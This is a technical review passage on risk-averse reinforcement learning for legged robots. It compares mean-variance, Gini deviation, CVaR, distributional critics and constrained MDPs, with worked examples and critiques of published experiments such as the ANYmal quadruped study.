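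Other methods avoid the split. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) kept running estimates of the average return and its variance, which they updated faster than the policy. They proved that their algorithms converge to a local optimum and demonstrated them on a portfolio problem. Xie and colleagues (2018) rewrote the squared average using the identity $x^2 = \max_y(2xy - y^2)$, so the learner adjusts an extra number $y$ alongside the policy instead of multiplying two estimates.

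Since $\omega$ averages to zero, one can also write the gradient as

$$\nabla J = E\big[\big(G - \lambda (G-\mu)^2\big)\,\omega\big].$$

In this form, an episode's score is its return minus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between that return and the average return. At $\lambda = 0.001$, an upright episode of the fast walker scores 299.6 and an episode with a fall scores −244.4. Training therefore pushes the policy away from falls more strongly than it would if an episode with a fall scored only its return of −100.

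### Why finding the best policy is hard

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the best plan from any state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem backwards, one step at a time. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) show in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that the principle fails when the objective includes the variance of the return.

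In one example, the first step earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the decision maker then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 makes the total exactly 1 every time, but the policy must remember the first reward to do this. Oddly, the decision maker also turns down an available point after a first reward of 1 to keep the total steady.

They then prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is whether a list of positive whole numbers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn the list into a decision problem. With probability ½, the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the decision maker passes through $n$ states and chooses a reward of $+r_i$ or $-r_i$ in each. The variance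 can be zero only if the second kind of episode also always totals 0, which requires signs that split the list evenly. An algorithm that determines whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore solve the puzzle.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms for policies that can use the reward accumulated so far, and these work when the rewards are reasonably small whole numbers. They prove a stronger hardness result for policies that use only the time and the current state, which rules out even algorithms of this kind unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Walking controllers usually use these more restricted policies.

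The hardness result is about guaranteed solutions to the worst cases. Training a neural network to maximise the average return does not guarantee finding the best policy either, so hardness alone is a weak reason to prefer the average. Hardness does explain why researchers often solve a substitute problem. For instance, *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) states the mean-variance objective but subtracts a capped estimate of the spread from the value of each action at every step. This restores a step-by-step recursion but presumably changes the optimum somewhat.

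### Variance of the reward at each step

A more common substitute is the variance of the reward in a single step, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where $R$ is the reward at a randomly drawn time step and earlier steps are more likely because of discounting. Bisi and colleagues proposed it in 2020 and proved that

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

so making the rewards even enough also limits the variance of the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the per-step variance by 10,000 and can be very loose.

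Zhang and colleagues simplified the method in 2021. They use the same identity for a square as Xie and colleagues and replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r y,$$

where $y$ is the current policy's average reward per step. Any standard algorithm can then train on $\hat r$, after which one updates $y$ and repeats.

Luo and colleagues object that the variance of the return and the variance of the per-step reward measure different things. If nothing in an episode is random, the return has zero variance, but the per-step variance is positive whenever the reward differs between steps. Penalizing per-step variance would therefore penalize a running robot whose speed rises and falls within every stride, even if every episode ended with the same total reward.

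A robot can also fall without much effect on the per-step variance. If a program averages only over the steps before an episode ends, a hopper that earns exactly 3 points a step until it falls has a per-step variance of zero, no matter how often it falls. BipedalWalker's penalty of 100 would raise the per-step variance, because the robot receives it all in one step.

The altered reward can also turn a good outcome into a bad one. Luo and colleagues calculated the altered goal reward at $\lambda = 0.2$ in a maze where every move loses 1 point, starting from a policy that wanders until time runs out. A goal reward of 20 becomes about −61, which still makes reaching the goal better than wandering for 100 steps, which returns about −95. A goal reward of 40 becomes about −282, so the best policy for the altered reward is to stay away from the goal.

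### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the average return by 10 and the variance by 100. At $\lambda = 0.0003$, the mean-variance objective selects the fast walker, but if the designer multiplies the rewards by 10 and keeps $\lambda$ the same, it selects the steady one. Luo and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because shrinking the rewards to stabilize training also changes which policy is best.

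Dividing $\lambda$ by 10 restores the original ranking, so the choice of units is more an inconvenience than a flaw. The noise in the gradient is a bigger problem. In the version with $G^2$, the variance part multiplies $\omega$ by $G^2 - 2\mu G$, which for the fast walker is −78,000 in an upright episode and 66,000 in one with a fall. These contributions cancel only on average, so a small batch gives a very noisy gradient. Subtracting the average return before squaring changes the two values to 400 and 144,400. The difference between them is the same, and so is the expected gradient, but the 95% of episodes without a fall contribute very little noise.

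### Good surprises

Unusually high returns increase variance, just as unusually low ones do. Suppose one policy always returns 0 and another returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. The second policy is never worse, but its average is 50 and its variance is 2,500, so it scores lower than the first under any variance penalty with a weight above $50/2{,}500 = 0.02$.

An episode whose return exceeds the average by $d$ scores $d - \lambda d^2$ more than an average episode. This difference is negative once $d$ exceeds $1/\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.001$ training discourages a high return only if it beats the average by more than 1,000 points. That cannot happen in BipedalWalker with a policy that already averages 280, since the maximum return is only a little over 300. For trained walkers, nearly all large deviations from the average are low returns.

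The objection is stronger early in training. If a hopper that averages 200 reaches 1,500 by chance, it has found the behavior it needs to learn, but the variance penalty, at the same weight, lowers that episode's score to −190, so the update makes the successful commands less likely. Adding the variance term only after the robot has learned to move would avoid this.

A robot that is having a good episode might also give up reward, as the decision maker does in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example. A hopper 100 points ahead of its usual total near the end of an episode could return to the average by falling about 33 steps early, and the objective would favour this at any weight above 0.01. To learn this behaviour, the policy would need a measurement of how far ahead it is.

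*Semi-variance*, which counts only the squared deviations of returns below the average, is a partial remedy. In the example with 0 and 100, the semi-variance is 1,250, because the chance of 100 raises the average and turns the 0 into a shortfall. With a weight above 0.04, the certain 0 still ranks higher. For the two walkers, the choice between variance and semi-variance hardly matters, since falls already account for 95% of the fast walker's variance and 99% of the steady one's.

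### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with a measure that the statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of two independent episodes of the same policy, then

$$D(G) = \tfrac12 E\,|G_1 - G_2|, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G) = \tfrac12 E\,(G_1 - G_2)^2 .$$

The only difference is that *Gini deviation* leaves out the square. It therefore scales with the rewards as the average does, and ten times the points means ten times the deviation. It is also never more than the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt3$. (Luo and colleagues print this inequality with the variance in place of the standard deviation, which cannot be right in general, since changing the units would break it.)

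For a return that takes one of two values, the Gini deviation is $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is 3.8 for the steady walker and 19 for the fast one. The objective $E[G] - \lambda D(G)$ is higher for the steady walker when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.25.

To estimate the gradient, Luo and colleagues use an equivalent definition, $D(G) = \int_0^1 q(u)(2u-1)\,du$, where $q(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. The objective is a weighted average of the sorted returns, with weights falling from $1+\lambda$ for the worst return to $1-\lambda$ for the best. If $\lambda$ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so a policy whose sorted returns are never worse than another's cannot rank lower. In the example with 0 and 100, the objective would favour a certain return of 0 only if $\lambda$ were above 2.

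Leaving out the square also makes the objective penalize rare disasters less. When falls are rare, the Gini term adds a penalty of roughly $\lambda\Delta$ per fall, so weights up to 1 can at most about double the total penalty for a fall. Selecting the careful walker, which never falls and returns 250, over the steady one would take a Gini weight of about 7, well outside the range in which a chance of a higher return can't lower the objective. The variance objective selects the careful walker at any weight above 0.018.

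Luo and colleagues tested the Gini method in tasks where they could easily see whether a policy avoided risk. The first was a small grid maze with a short path through a cell that gave −15, −1 or 13 points, and a longer path that avoided the cell. With a goal reward of 20, the standard mean-variance method with double sampling performed well. Raising the goal reward to 40 did not change the variance of the safe path, but the mean-variance method and two of its variants did worse. The Gini method found the safe path in both cases. The other methods' worse performance may come partly from squaring returns before subtracting the average.

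In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft earns 100 points for coming to rest on the ground. The team added random points, with a standard deviation of 90, for landing on the right-hand side. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method had about the same return as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often.

The team also used three standard control tasks, including HalfCheetah, with noisy rewards in part of the track. The Gini method had higher returns and spent less time in the noisy area than the other methods based on the variance of the return. Zhang and colleagues' per-step method also learned to avoid the area in all three tasks. The team tried to add similar noise to other robot tasks, but then even a risk-neutral learner failed.

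In all of these tasks, the risk was noise that the team added to the reward, and this noise was equally likely to raise or lower it. None of the results measures how often a walking robot fell.

### Later comparisons

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compared nine measures of spread. They also replaced the biased Gini gradient estimate of 2023 with an unbiased one. Variance and semi-variance often produced policies that were neither cautious nor good at the task. The most consistent measures were Gini deviation and *CVaR deviation*, which is the average return minus the average return of the worst episodes (here, the worst 20%). Both led to left-hand landings in more than 80% of Lunar Lander episodes, compared with less than 60% for standard deviation. In HalfCheetah, every measure except variance and semi-variance gave higher returns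 than a risk-neutral learner.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failure of variance to noisy gradients, and in the maze they measured much noisier gradients for variance and semi-variance than for the other measures. Their choice of weights may matter just as much. In Lunar Lander, they tried weights from 0.2 to 0.8 for every measure, even though variance is in squared points. With the weights they chose, and with the added noise at a standard deviation of 100, the penalty for always landing on the right is about 4,000 points under variance, 40 under standard deviation and 34 under Gini deviation.

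At the chosen variance weight of 0.4, an episode whose return is more than 2.5 points above the average scores worse than an average episode. A spacecraft that lands for the first time beats its average by much more, so training would steer it away from landing again. The 2023 experiment used the same weight for its standard mean-variance method, and this was the smallest weight tested. Under all four kinds of noise in the 2025 maze, the best weight for variance and semi-variance was the lowest of the 15 tested, which suggests that even smaller weights might have worked. These experiments show that variance is easy to misuse, but they are weaker evidence that a well-chosen weight would fail.

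*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) trains policies from recorded data on two maze tasks, using the same algorithm with different objectives. Its own method, which smoothly reweights the whole predicted return distribution, had a higher success rate on both tasks than all nine alternatives, including mean-variance. On one task, maximising the average succeeded in 38% of episodes and optimising the worst outcomes in 54%, with a spread of 16 points between training runs. Success means reaching the goal, so this comparison does not count falls either.

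## The case for optimising the worst outcomes

Variance is an indirect measure of falls because it also rises when some episodes go unusually well. A designer who cares about falls can instead ignore the good episodes and pick the policy whose worst episodes are least bad. This requires a definition of "worst", and two from finance are commonly used.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The *value at risk* at level $\alpha$, $q_\alpha$, is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, meaning the lowest value such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes return that much or less. At the 5% level, it is 280 for the steady walker, which falls in only 1% of episodes, and −100 for the fast walker. Value at risk does not depend on how bad the episodes below the quantile are, and it can jump when $\alpha$ changes slightly. At the 6% level, the fast walker's value at risk is 300, which makes it look better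 than the steady walker.

CVaR averages over the whole of the worst fraction $\alpha$. The worst 5% of the steady walker's episodes consist of the 1% with a fall and another 4% that return 280, so its 5% CVaR is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-100) + 0.04 \times 280}{0.05} = 204 .$$

For the fast walker, the worst 5% are exactly the episodes with a fall, and the CVaR is −100.

Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. That works for continuous returns, but for the steady walker it gives 276.2, the ordinary average, because every return is at or below 280. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula avoids the problem:

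$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_s \Big\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(s-G)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Raising $s$ by one point adds 1 to the first term and $P(G<s)/\alpha$ to the amount subtracted. The expression therefore stops rising once a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes lies below $s$, which happens at the value at risk. For the steady walker, $s = 280$ gives $280 - 20 \times 0.01 \times 380 = 204$. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, treat such distributions in detail, since they arise whenever one works with a finite set of scenarios or samples.

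When returns take only two values and the probability of a fall, $p$, is less than $\alpha$, CVaR equals the upright return minus $p\Delta/\alpha$, where $\Delta$ is the return lost in a fall. At the 5% level, a fall counts 20 times as much as it does in the average, which for the steady walker is equivalent to an extra penalty of 7,220 points per fall. The careful walker, which never falls and returns 250, has a higher CVaR than the steady walker at every level below about 12.7%.

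When falls are at least as common as $\alpha$, the CVaR of a two-valued return doesn't depend on how common they are. A robot that falls in half its episodes has the same 5% CVaR as the fast walker. At levels of 1% or less, both walkers have the same CVaR, −100. The level therefore has to suit the fall rates one wants to compare, though here the steady walker has the higher CVaR at every level between 1% and 81%.

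### A lower bound from the average and the standard deviation

A return with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ always satisfies

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} .$$

The bound follows from the earlier formula for the variance, with the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes in place of those with a fall. If the average return of these episodes is $c$, it is $(\mu-c)/(1-\alpha)$ below the average of the rest. This gap contributes $(\mu-c)^2\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to the variance, so $\sigma^2$ is at least that large, which rearranges to the bound.

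The two sides are equal when returns do not vary within either group. The fast walker meets this condition at the 5% level, so the bound equals its CVaR: $280 - 87.2 \times 4.36 = -100$. For the steady walker the bound is 111, well below its true CVaR of 204, because its worst 5% of episodes include both falls and good episodes.

Like Cantelli's inequality, the bound limits how bad the worst outcomes can be, but a large standard deviation doesn't imply that they are that bad. A policy that returned 193 or 367 with equal probability would have the same average and standard deviation as the fast walker, but a 5% CVaR of 193.

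### Which risk measures suit a robot

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for CVaR and its relatives from first principles. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. A risk measure is then a rule that turns a distribution of costs into a deposit, and they propose six conditions for a sensible rule:

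1. If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large (*monotonicity*).
2. A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
3. Multiplying every cost by a number multiplies the deposit by that number, as when one changes currency.
4. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits (*subadditivity*), since one may do well when the other fails.
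5. If their costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
6. Two robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Value at risk fails the fourth, and Majumdar and Pavone show that it can be badly misleading. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. Choosing the controller with the lower value at risk at the 30% level would mean choosing the second.

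Mean-variance fails monotonicity, as the earlier choice between a certain 0 and an even chance of 100 showed. Majumdar and Pavone also list it as failing the second condition. This seems to be a mistake, because adding a fixed cost raises the average by the same amount and doesn't change the variance.

Measures that satisfy all six conditions are called *distortion risk measures*, and each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The argument therefore supports a family of measures ranging from the plain average to the worst case, but a designer cannot use it to choose a level.

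CVaR is also useful to anyone who distrusts a simulator, because the 5% CVaR is the lowest average return that could result if the true probability of any outcome were up to 20 times the assumed one. If the steady walker fell in 20% of episodes instead of 1%, its average would be $0.8 \times 280 - 0.2 \times 100 = 204$.

I would not rely too heavily on the axioms for walking. Majumdar and Pavone doubt whether the fourth and fifth conditions make sense for low-level control. A humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what separate deposits for them would mean. They also start from costs in money, whereas the 100 points that BipedalWalker deducts for a fall are arbitrary. They warn that adding risk aversion by reshaping the cost can turn into "cost function hacking", but CVaR needs a well-shaped reward too. A late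 fall in Hopper reduces the return only slightly, so no choice of CVaR level will make it count as a disaster.

### The worst case

As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the lowest return that can occur. The older *worst-case* or *minimax* criterion maximises that lowest return directly. Majumdar and Pavone consider this criterion reasonable for some low-level tasks, such as tracking a planned path, but too conservative in general, because a self-driving car designed only to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

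The criterion likewise ranks the two walkers equally, because both have a worst return of −100. It ranks a robot that stands still and scores 0 above both. If the simulator includes pushes strong enough to topple any moving robot, every gait has about the same worst return. A gait that fell once in a million episodes would then rank no higher than one that fell in half of them.

### Learning from the worst episodes

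Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a policy gradient for CVaR. With $\omega$ as before, the direction in parameter space that makes an episode's commands more probable, it is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(G - q_\alpha)\,\omega\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le q_\alpha\}\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 for episodes at or below the value at risk and 0 for the others. One can read this off the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. At the best $s$, a small change in $s$ makes no difference to the result, so only the changing probabilities of the episodes matter. An update goes as follows:

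1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and sort their returns.
2. Take the return in position $\alpha N$ from the bottom, rounded up, as the estimate $\tilde q$ of the value at risk.
3. For each episode at or below $\tilde q$, multiply $\omega$ by $G - \tilde q$, which is zero or negative.
4. Add these up, divide by $\alpha N$, and move the parameters a small step in that direction.

Subtracting a constant from the return does not bias the ordinary policy gradient, because $\omega$ averages to zero over all episodes. Its average over the worst 5% of episodes is not zero, so the choice of constant matters. Tamar and colleagues prove that the value at risk is the right constant to subtract in this case, and give an example in which leaving it out makes the error arbitrarily large.

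With 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the update uses only the five worst. The fifth-worst sets $\tilde q$, so its weight is zero and only four contribute. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists this waste of episodes as one of the method's two main limitations, along with gradients that vanish when returns are not continuous.

The two walkers show both. The fast walker falls at least five times in about 56% of batches of 100. In those batches $\tilde q$ is −100 and every weight is zero, so the policy does not change despite the falls. The steady walker has no falls in 37% of batches, which also produce no update, and most of its other batches contain just one or two. Real returns vary more than this, so exact zeros are rarer. But if the fast walker fell at different points along the course, its worst 5% would still consist almost entirely of falls, and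 the update would mainly discourage those earliest in the course.

A larger batch helps, but collecting 100 episodes in the 5% tail requires running 2,000. Tamar and colleagues used *importance sampling*, which draws episodes from a distribution where bad outcomes are more common, then reweights them to correct for the difference. This clearly improved their results, though they tested it on Tetris, not a robot. They also proved that repeated updates converge to a local optimum, given enough samples. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) instead builds the cautious policy partly out of a risk-neutral one. This should work best when the two policies need to act differently in only a few states.

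### Critics that predict a distribution

A *distributional critic* uses every episode. An ordinary critic is a network that predicts the average future return from the robot's current state. Training favours commands that lead to a higher return than the critic predicted. The distributional version outputs $N$ numbers, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_N$, that estimate evenly spaced quantiles of the future return.

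Each update to the critic uses a step that earned reward $r$ and led to a new state. The update multiplies the critic's predictions for the new state by $\gamma$, adds $r$, and moves the old state's quantiles towards the results. Over many updates, low values spread back from the moments just before a fall to the steps that led up to it.

To get a single cautious value from the quantiles, one takes a weighted average

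$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big[ g\big(\tfrac{k}{N}\big) - g\big(\tfrac{k-1}{N}\big) \Big]\,\theta_k ,$$

where $g$ is a *distortion* function that rises from 0 to 1. With $g(\tau)=\tau$, this is the ordinary average. With $g(\tau)=\min(\tau/\alpha, 1)$ it is CVaR, which weights the lowest quantiles equally and ignores the rest. The *Wang measure* uses

$$g(\tau) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\big),$$

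where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A positive $\beta$ moves weight towards low returns but leaves some on every quantile. With $\beta = 1.5$, the steady walker's 1% of falls has a weight of 20% and the fast walker's 5% a weight of 44%, so their values are 202 and 123. The fast walker's value would keep dropping if it fell more often, whereas its 5% CVaR is already as low as it can go.

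A critic with too few quantiles can leave rare falls out of its estimates. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) uses a common scheme in which a critic with 20 quantiles would estimate the 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% quantiles and so on. For the steady walker, all 20 are 280 at the start of an episode, so the critic would give a 5% CVaR of 280 instead of 204. At least 50 quantiles are needed to capture the falls. The problem is smaller later in the episode, since a robot that has begun to stumble is much more likely to fall.

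### Risk over the whole episode and risk at each step

The CVaR discussed so far applies to the return of the whole episode, and researchers call it *static* CVaR. *Dynamic* or *nested* CVaR applies the measure again at every step, to the sum of the next reward and the nested CVaR of the rewards after it. The two values can differ greatly.

Suppose a robot earns either 100 or 0 on each half of a course, with equal and independent probability. The total is 0 in a quarter of episodes, 100 in half and 200 in a quarter. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the static CVaR is 50, because half of the worst episodes total 0 and the other half total 100. The nested CVaR uses the worse result on both halves, so it is 0. Over ten such stretches, the nested CVaR would equal the return of an episode that happens about once in a thousand. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023)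 states more generally that dynamic risk compounds the chance of poor outcomes at every step.

The nested CVaR can also err the other way, by being higher than the static CVaR. Suppose a robot is equally likely to meet flat or rough ground, and its return is measured relative to a target. On flat ground it meets the target exactly. On rough ground it finishes 10 points above the target with probability 0.75 and 10 points below with probability 0.25. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the CVaR is 0 on either kind of ground, so the nested CVaR is also 0. But the static CVaR is calculated before the type of ground is known. The worst half of all episodes then includes every episode that finishes below the target, so the static CVaR is −2.5.

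Majumdar and Pavone object that static CVaR can lead a planner to reject a policy at the outset and then find it acceptable in every situation that might follow. They therefore recommend nesting one-step risk measures for sequential decisions, although they concede that the result is hard to interpret. I find this a serious drawback for falls, because a designer can describe the worst 5% of episodes but would struggle to explain what it means to assume the worst 5% at each of 1,000 steps.

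As with the variance of the return, the best policy for static CVaR may depend on the reward collected so far, which walking controllers usually do not receive as an input. Lim and Malik point out that a robot that has already collected a lot of reward can accept more risk in its next action.

At each step, many algorithms with distributional critics choose the action with the highest CVaR of the remaining return, and estimate future returns on the assumption that they will keep choosing this way. Lim and Malik prove that this can miss both the static and the nested optimum.

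The following numbers illustrate one of their counterexamples. In 80% of episodes, the robot earns 100 points and the episode ends. In the other 20%, it reaches a gap with no points and can either stop for 5 points or jump, which earns 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst 10% of jumps all earn 0, so the algorithm stops at the gap for 5 points, and the 10% CVaR of the whole episode is 5. If the robot always jumped, only 4% of episodes would earn 0, and the CVaR would be 60.

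Some methods target the true static optimum. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) tracks a running total of reward, searches over the starting value of that total, and proves that the resulting policy comes close to the best static CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses a distributional critic to optimise the static form of a wider family of measures, weighted averages of CVaRs.

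### Spreading the signal over the episode

The standard way to track the reward goes back to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). The method fixes a threshold $s$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and gives the policy an extra input $z$, the reward so far minus $s$. Without discounting, $z$ starts at $-s$ and changes by the reward $r$ at each step. For that threshold, the policy maximises the average of $\min(0, z)$ at the end of the episode, which is the negative of the shortfall. The method then searches for the best threshold.

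With this set-up the learner receives nothing until the episode is over. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, replace the single final reward with one at each step,

$$\tilde r = \min(0,\, z + r) - \min(0,\, z).$$

When the redistributed rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the final shortfall and a constant, so the best policy doesn't change. For example, if a hopper earns 3 points a step and the threshold is 600, its redistributed reward is 3 a step for the first 200 steps and zero after that, because points earned beyond the threshold can't reduce the shortfall.

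With discounting, the update is $z' = (z + r)/\gamma$. Muni and colleagues work through an episode with $\gamma = 0.5$, a threshold of zero and rewards of +1, −3 and +1. The redistributed rewards are 0, −1 and +1. The first reward only builds a reserve, the loss of 3 uses it up and leaves a shortfall, and the last reward makes up part of that shortfall. Both reward sequences have a discounted sum of −0.25.

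Redistributing the reward also makes the value updates converge to the correct values from any bounded start. In the older version, each update sets a state's value to $\gamma$ times the next state's value, so repeated updates shrink any table of bounded values to zero.

Computation requires rounding $z$ to a grid. The error is guaranteed to be at most $\gamma/\big((1-\gamma)\alpha\big)$ times the grid spacing, a factor of 1,980 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. For a hopper that earns at most 3 points a step, a grid of 5,000 values would guarantee the CVaR only to within about 240 points, when the largest possible discounted return is 300. The actual error may be far smaller, and in the team's tests the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer.

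Those tests used a small grid world in which a robot loses 1 point per move and 10 points for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. As $\alpha$ decreased, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. A single training run produced the policies for all levels of $\alpha$. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with neural networks on a walking robot, and Muni and colleagues list that extension as future work.

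### A quadruped with adjustable risk aversion

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cautious objective on the four-legged robot ANYmal. They started from PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and gave it a distributional critic, which predicts quantiles of the return. At every state they distorted these quantiles, mostly with the Wang measure, and used the resulting value to decide which commands did better than expected. The policy also takes the risk parameter $\beta$ as an input. They drew $\beta$ at random during training, so an operator can make the same network more or less cautious while the robot walks.

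The method applies the distortion at every state to the return still to come, so it is one of the methods that Muni and colleagues describe as optimising neither static nor nested risk. It can still be useful, but one can't assume that its policies give the best returns in the worst 5% of episodes. The reward also included a bonus for staying alive and penalties for collisions that grew with the force of impact. The experiment therefore tests risk aversion on top of a reward that already penalises accidents.

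Schneider and colleagues first checked whether the new critic hurt performance. With $\beta$ set to neutral, their method had an average return of 27.62 over ten training runs, compared with 27.86 for ordinary PPO over the same number of runs. DSAC, an earlier distributional algorithm, reached 21.1 and did not learn a proper gait.

On a simulated obstacle course, the risk-seeking policy walked faster than the risk-averse one and usually got over a 55-centimetre barrier, but it fell in most attempts to descend steep stairs and often crashed when it stepped into an 85-centimetre pit. The risk-averse policy descended the stairs safely every time and did not attempt the barrier or the pit.

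For the main comparison, the team placed 72 robots on each patch of terrain, facing in all directions, and commanded them to walk forward at 1 metre per second. They recorded the average return, the error in following the commanded speed, and the share of episodes that ended early, which is the study's closest measure to a fall rate. As risk aversion increased, fewer episodes ended early, but the robots followed the commanded speed less closely. The average return, scored with the original reward, still generally rose on this terrain.

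The experiment compared the method with two versions of PPO that adjust risk only through the reward. The first multiplied the reward for following the command by a number between 0 and 2. The second applied the Wang measure to the separate terms of the reward at each step, and could learn only within a narrow range of settings. Both showed the same trade-off between avoiding early endings and following commands, but with lower returns, and the second also had many early endings. At the first version's most cautious setting, the multiplier was zero, so the robot earned nothing for following commands and stopped walking. Neither version raised the penalty for accidents, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a well-chosen fall penalty would have performed.

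Plain CVaR performed worst among the variants of Schneider and colleagues' method. They suspect that training is less stable when the measure ignores part of the predicted distribution. This explanation is consistent with the weakness of the CVaR gradient.

These comparisons use only one training run per method. The error bands in the graphs show variation across starting positions for one trained network, not across training runs, so some of the gaps may be luck. The team also did not report the average of the worst returns, which a risk-averse policy should improve.

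In the hardware test, the ANYmal had to climb a step at a commanded 1.2 metres per second. There were 45 trials across three settings and two step heights. The text reports eight trials per setting on the 41-centimetre step and seven on the 27-centimetre step, but the published percentages fit only if those numbers are swapped (85.7%, for instance, is six out of seven), so the counts below follow the percentages.

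| Setting | 27 cm: refused | Failed | Succeeded | 41 cm: refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The sign of $\beta$ is also inconsistent. A positive $\beta$ means risk aversion in the description of the method, as in the Wang formula above, but in the hardware results the risk-averse policy has $\beta = -1.5$ and the risk-seeking one has $\beta = +1.5$. The refusals suggest that the verbal labels are right, but anyone who reuses the settings should check the sign.

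In this test, a failure was any attempt that did not get the robot up the step, whether or not it fell. On the high step, which no policy could climb, the risk-averse robot behaved as it should, mostly standing in front of the step and ignoring the command. On the lower step, the risk-seeking policy succeeded more than twice as often as the risk-averse one. It also failed three times in eight tries against four, though that difference is too small to mean much by itself. The risk-averse robot attempted the lower step six times and failed in four of those attempts, so it was cautious in sometimes not attempting the step, but there is no sign that it climbed more safely.

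## The case for limiting falls with a constraint

A designer has to choose a fall penalty, a variance weight or a CVaR level before training, and none of these numbers translates directly into a fall rate. With a constraint, the designer states how often the robot may fall, say in 2% of episodes. The learner then searches for the policy with the highest average return within that limit.

### Why keep safety apart from reward

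In the two-walkers example, the preference switches from the fast walker to the steady one at an extra penalty of 95 points. A designer could find that number only by measuring both walkers first, and multiplying all rewards by 10 would change it to 950. A 2% limit on falls would mean the same thing after that change, and an engineer can discuss it with people who have never seen the reward formula.

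Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) write in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that using a separate safety signal and limiting its expected value is close to standard practice. They follow Ray and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 that constrained optimisation should be the main framework for safe reinforcement learning. The argument is that designers who use a single reward function must fix the trade-off between safety and performance in advance, which they rarely do well.

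The designer still has to define a fall, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues are partly right that a cost signal can be as hard to design as a reward. If the cost in Hopper were 1 whenever the torso tilted by 11 degrees, the cap would apply to leaning as well as falling. A cap also treats all fall rates below it as equally good, so under a 2% cap the learner has no reason to prefer a policy that falls in 1% of episodes unless that policy also has a higher return. A penalty better suits someone who would give up some return for every fall avoided.

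### The constrained decision problem

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the usual formal model of reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A *constrained MDP* adds a second signal, the *cost* $c_t$, and a limit $d$. The task is

$$\max_\pi\; E[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t .$$

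Suppose the cost is 1 at the step where the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the fall. The total cost $C$ is then 1 in an episode with a fall and 0 in any other, so its expected value is the probability of a fall. Setting $d = 0.02$ therefore caps that probability at 2%.

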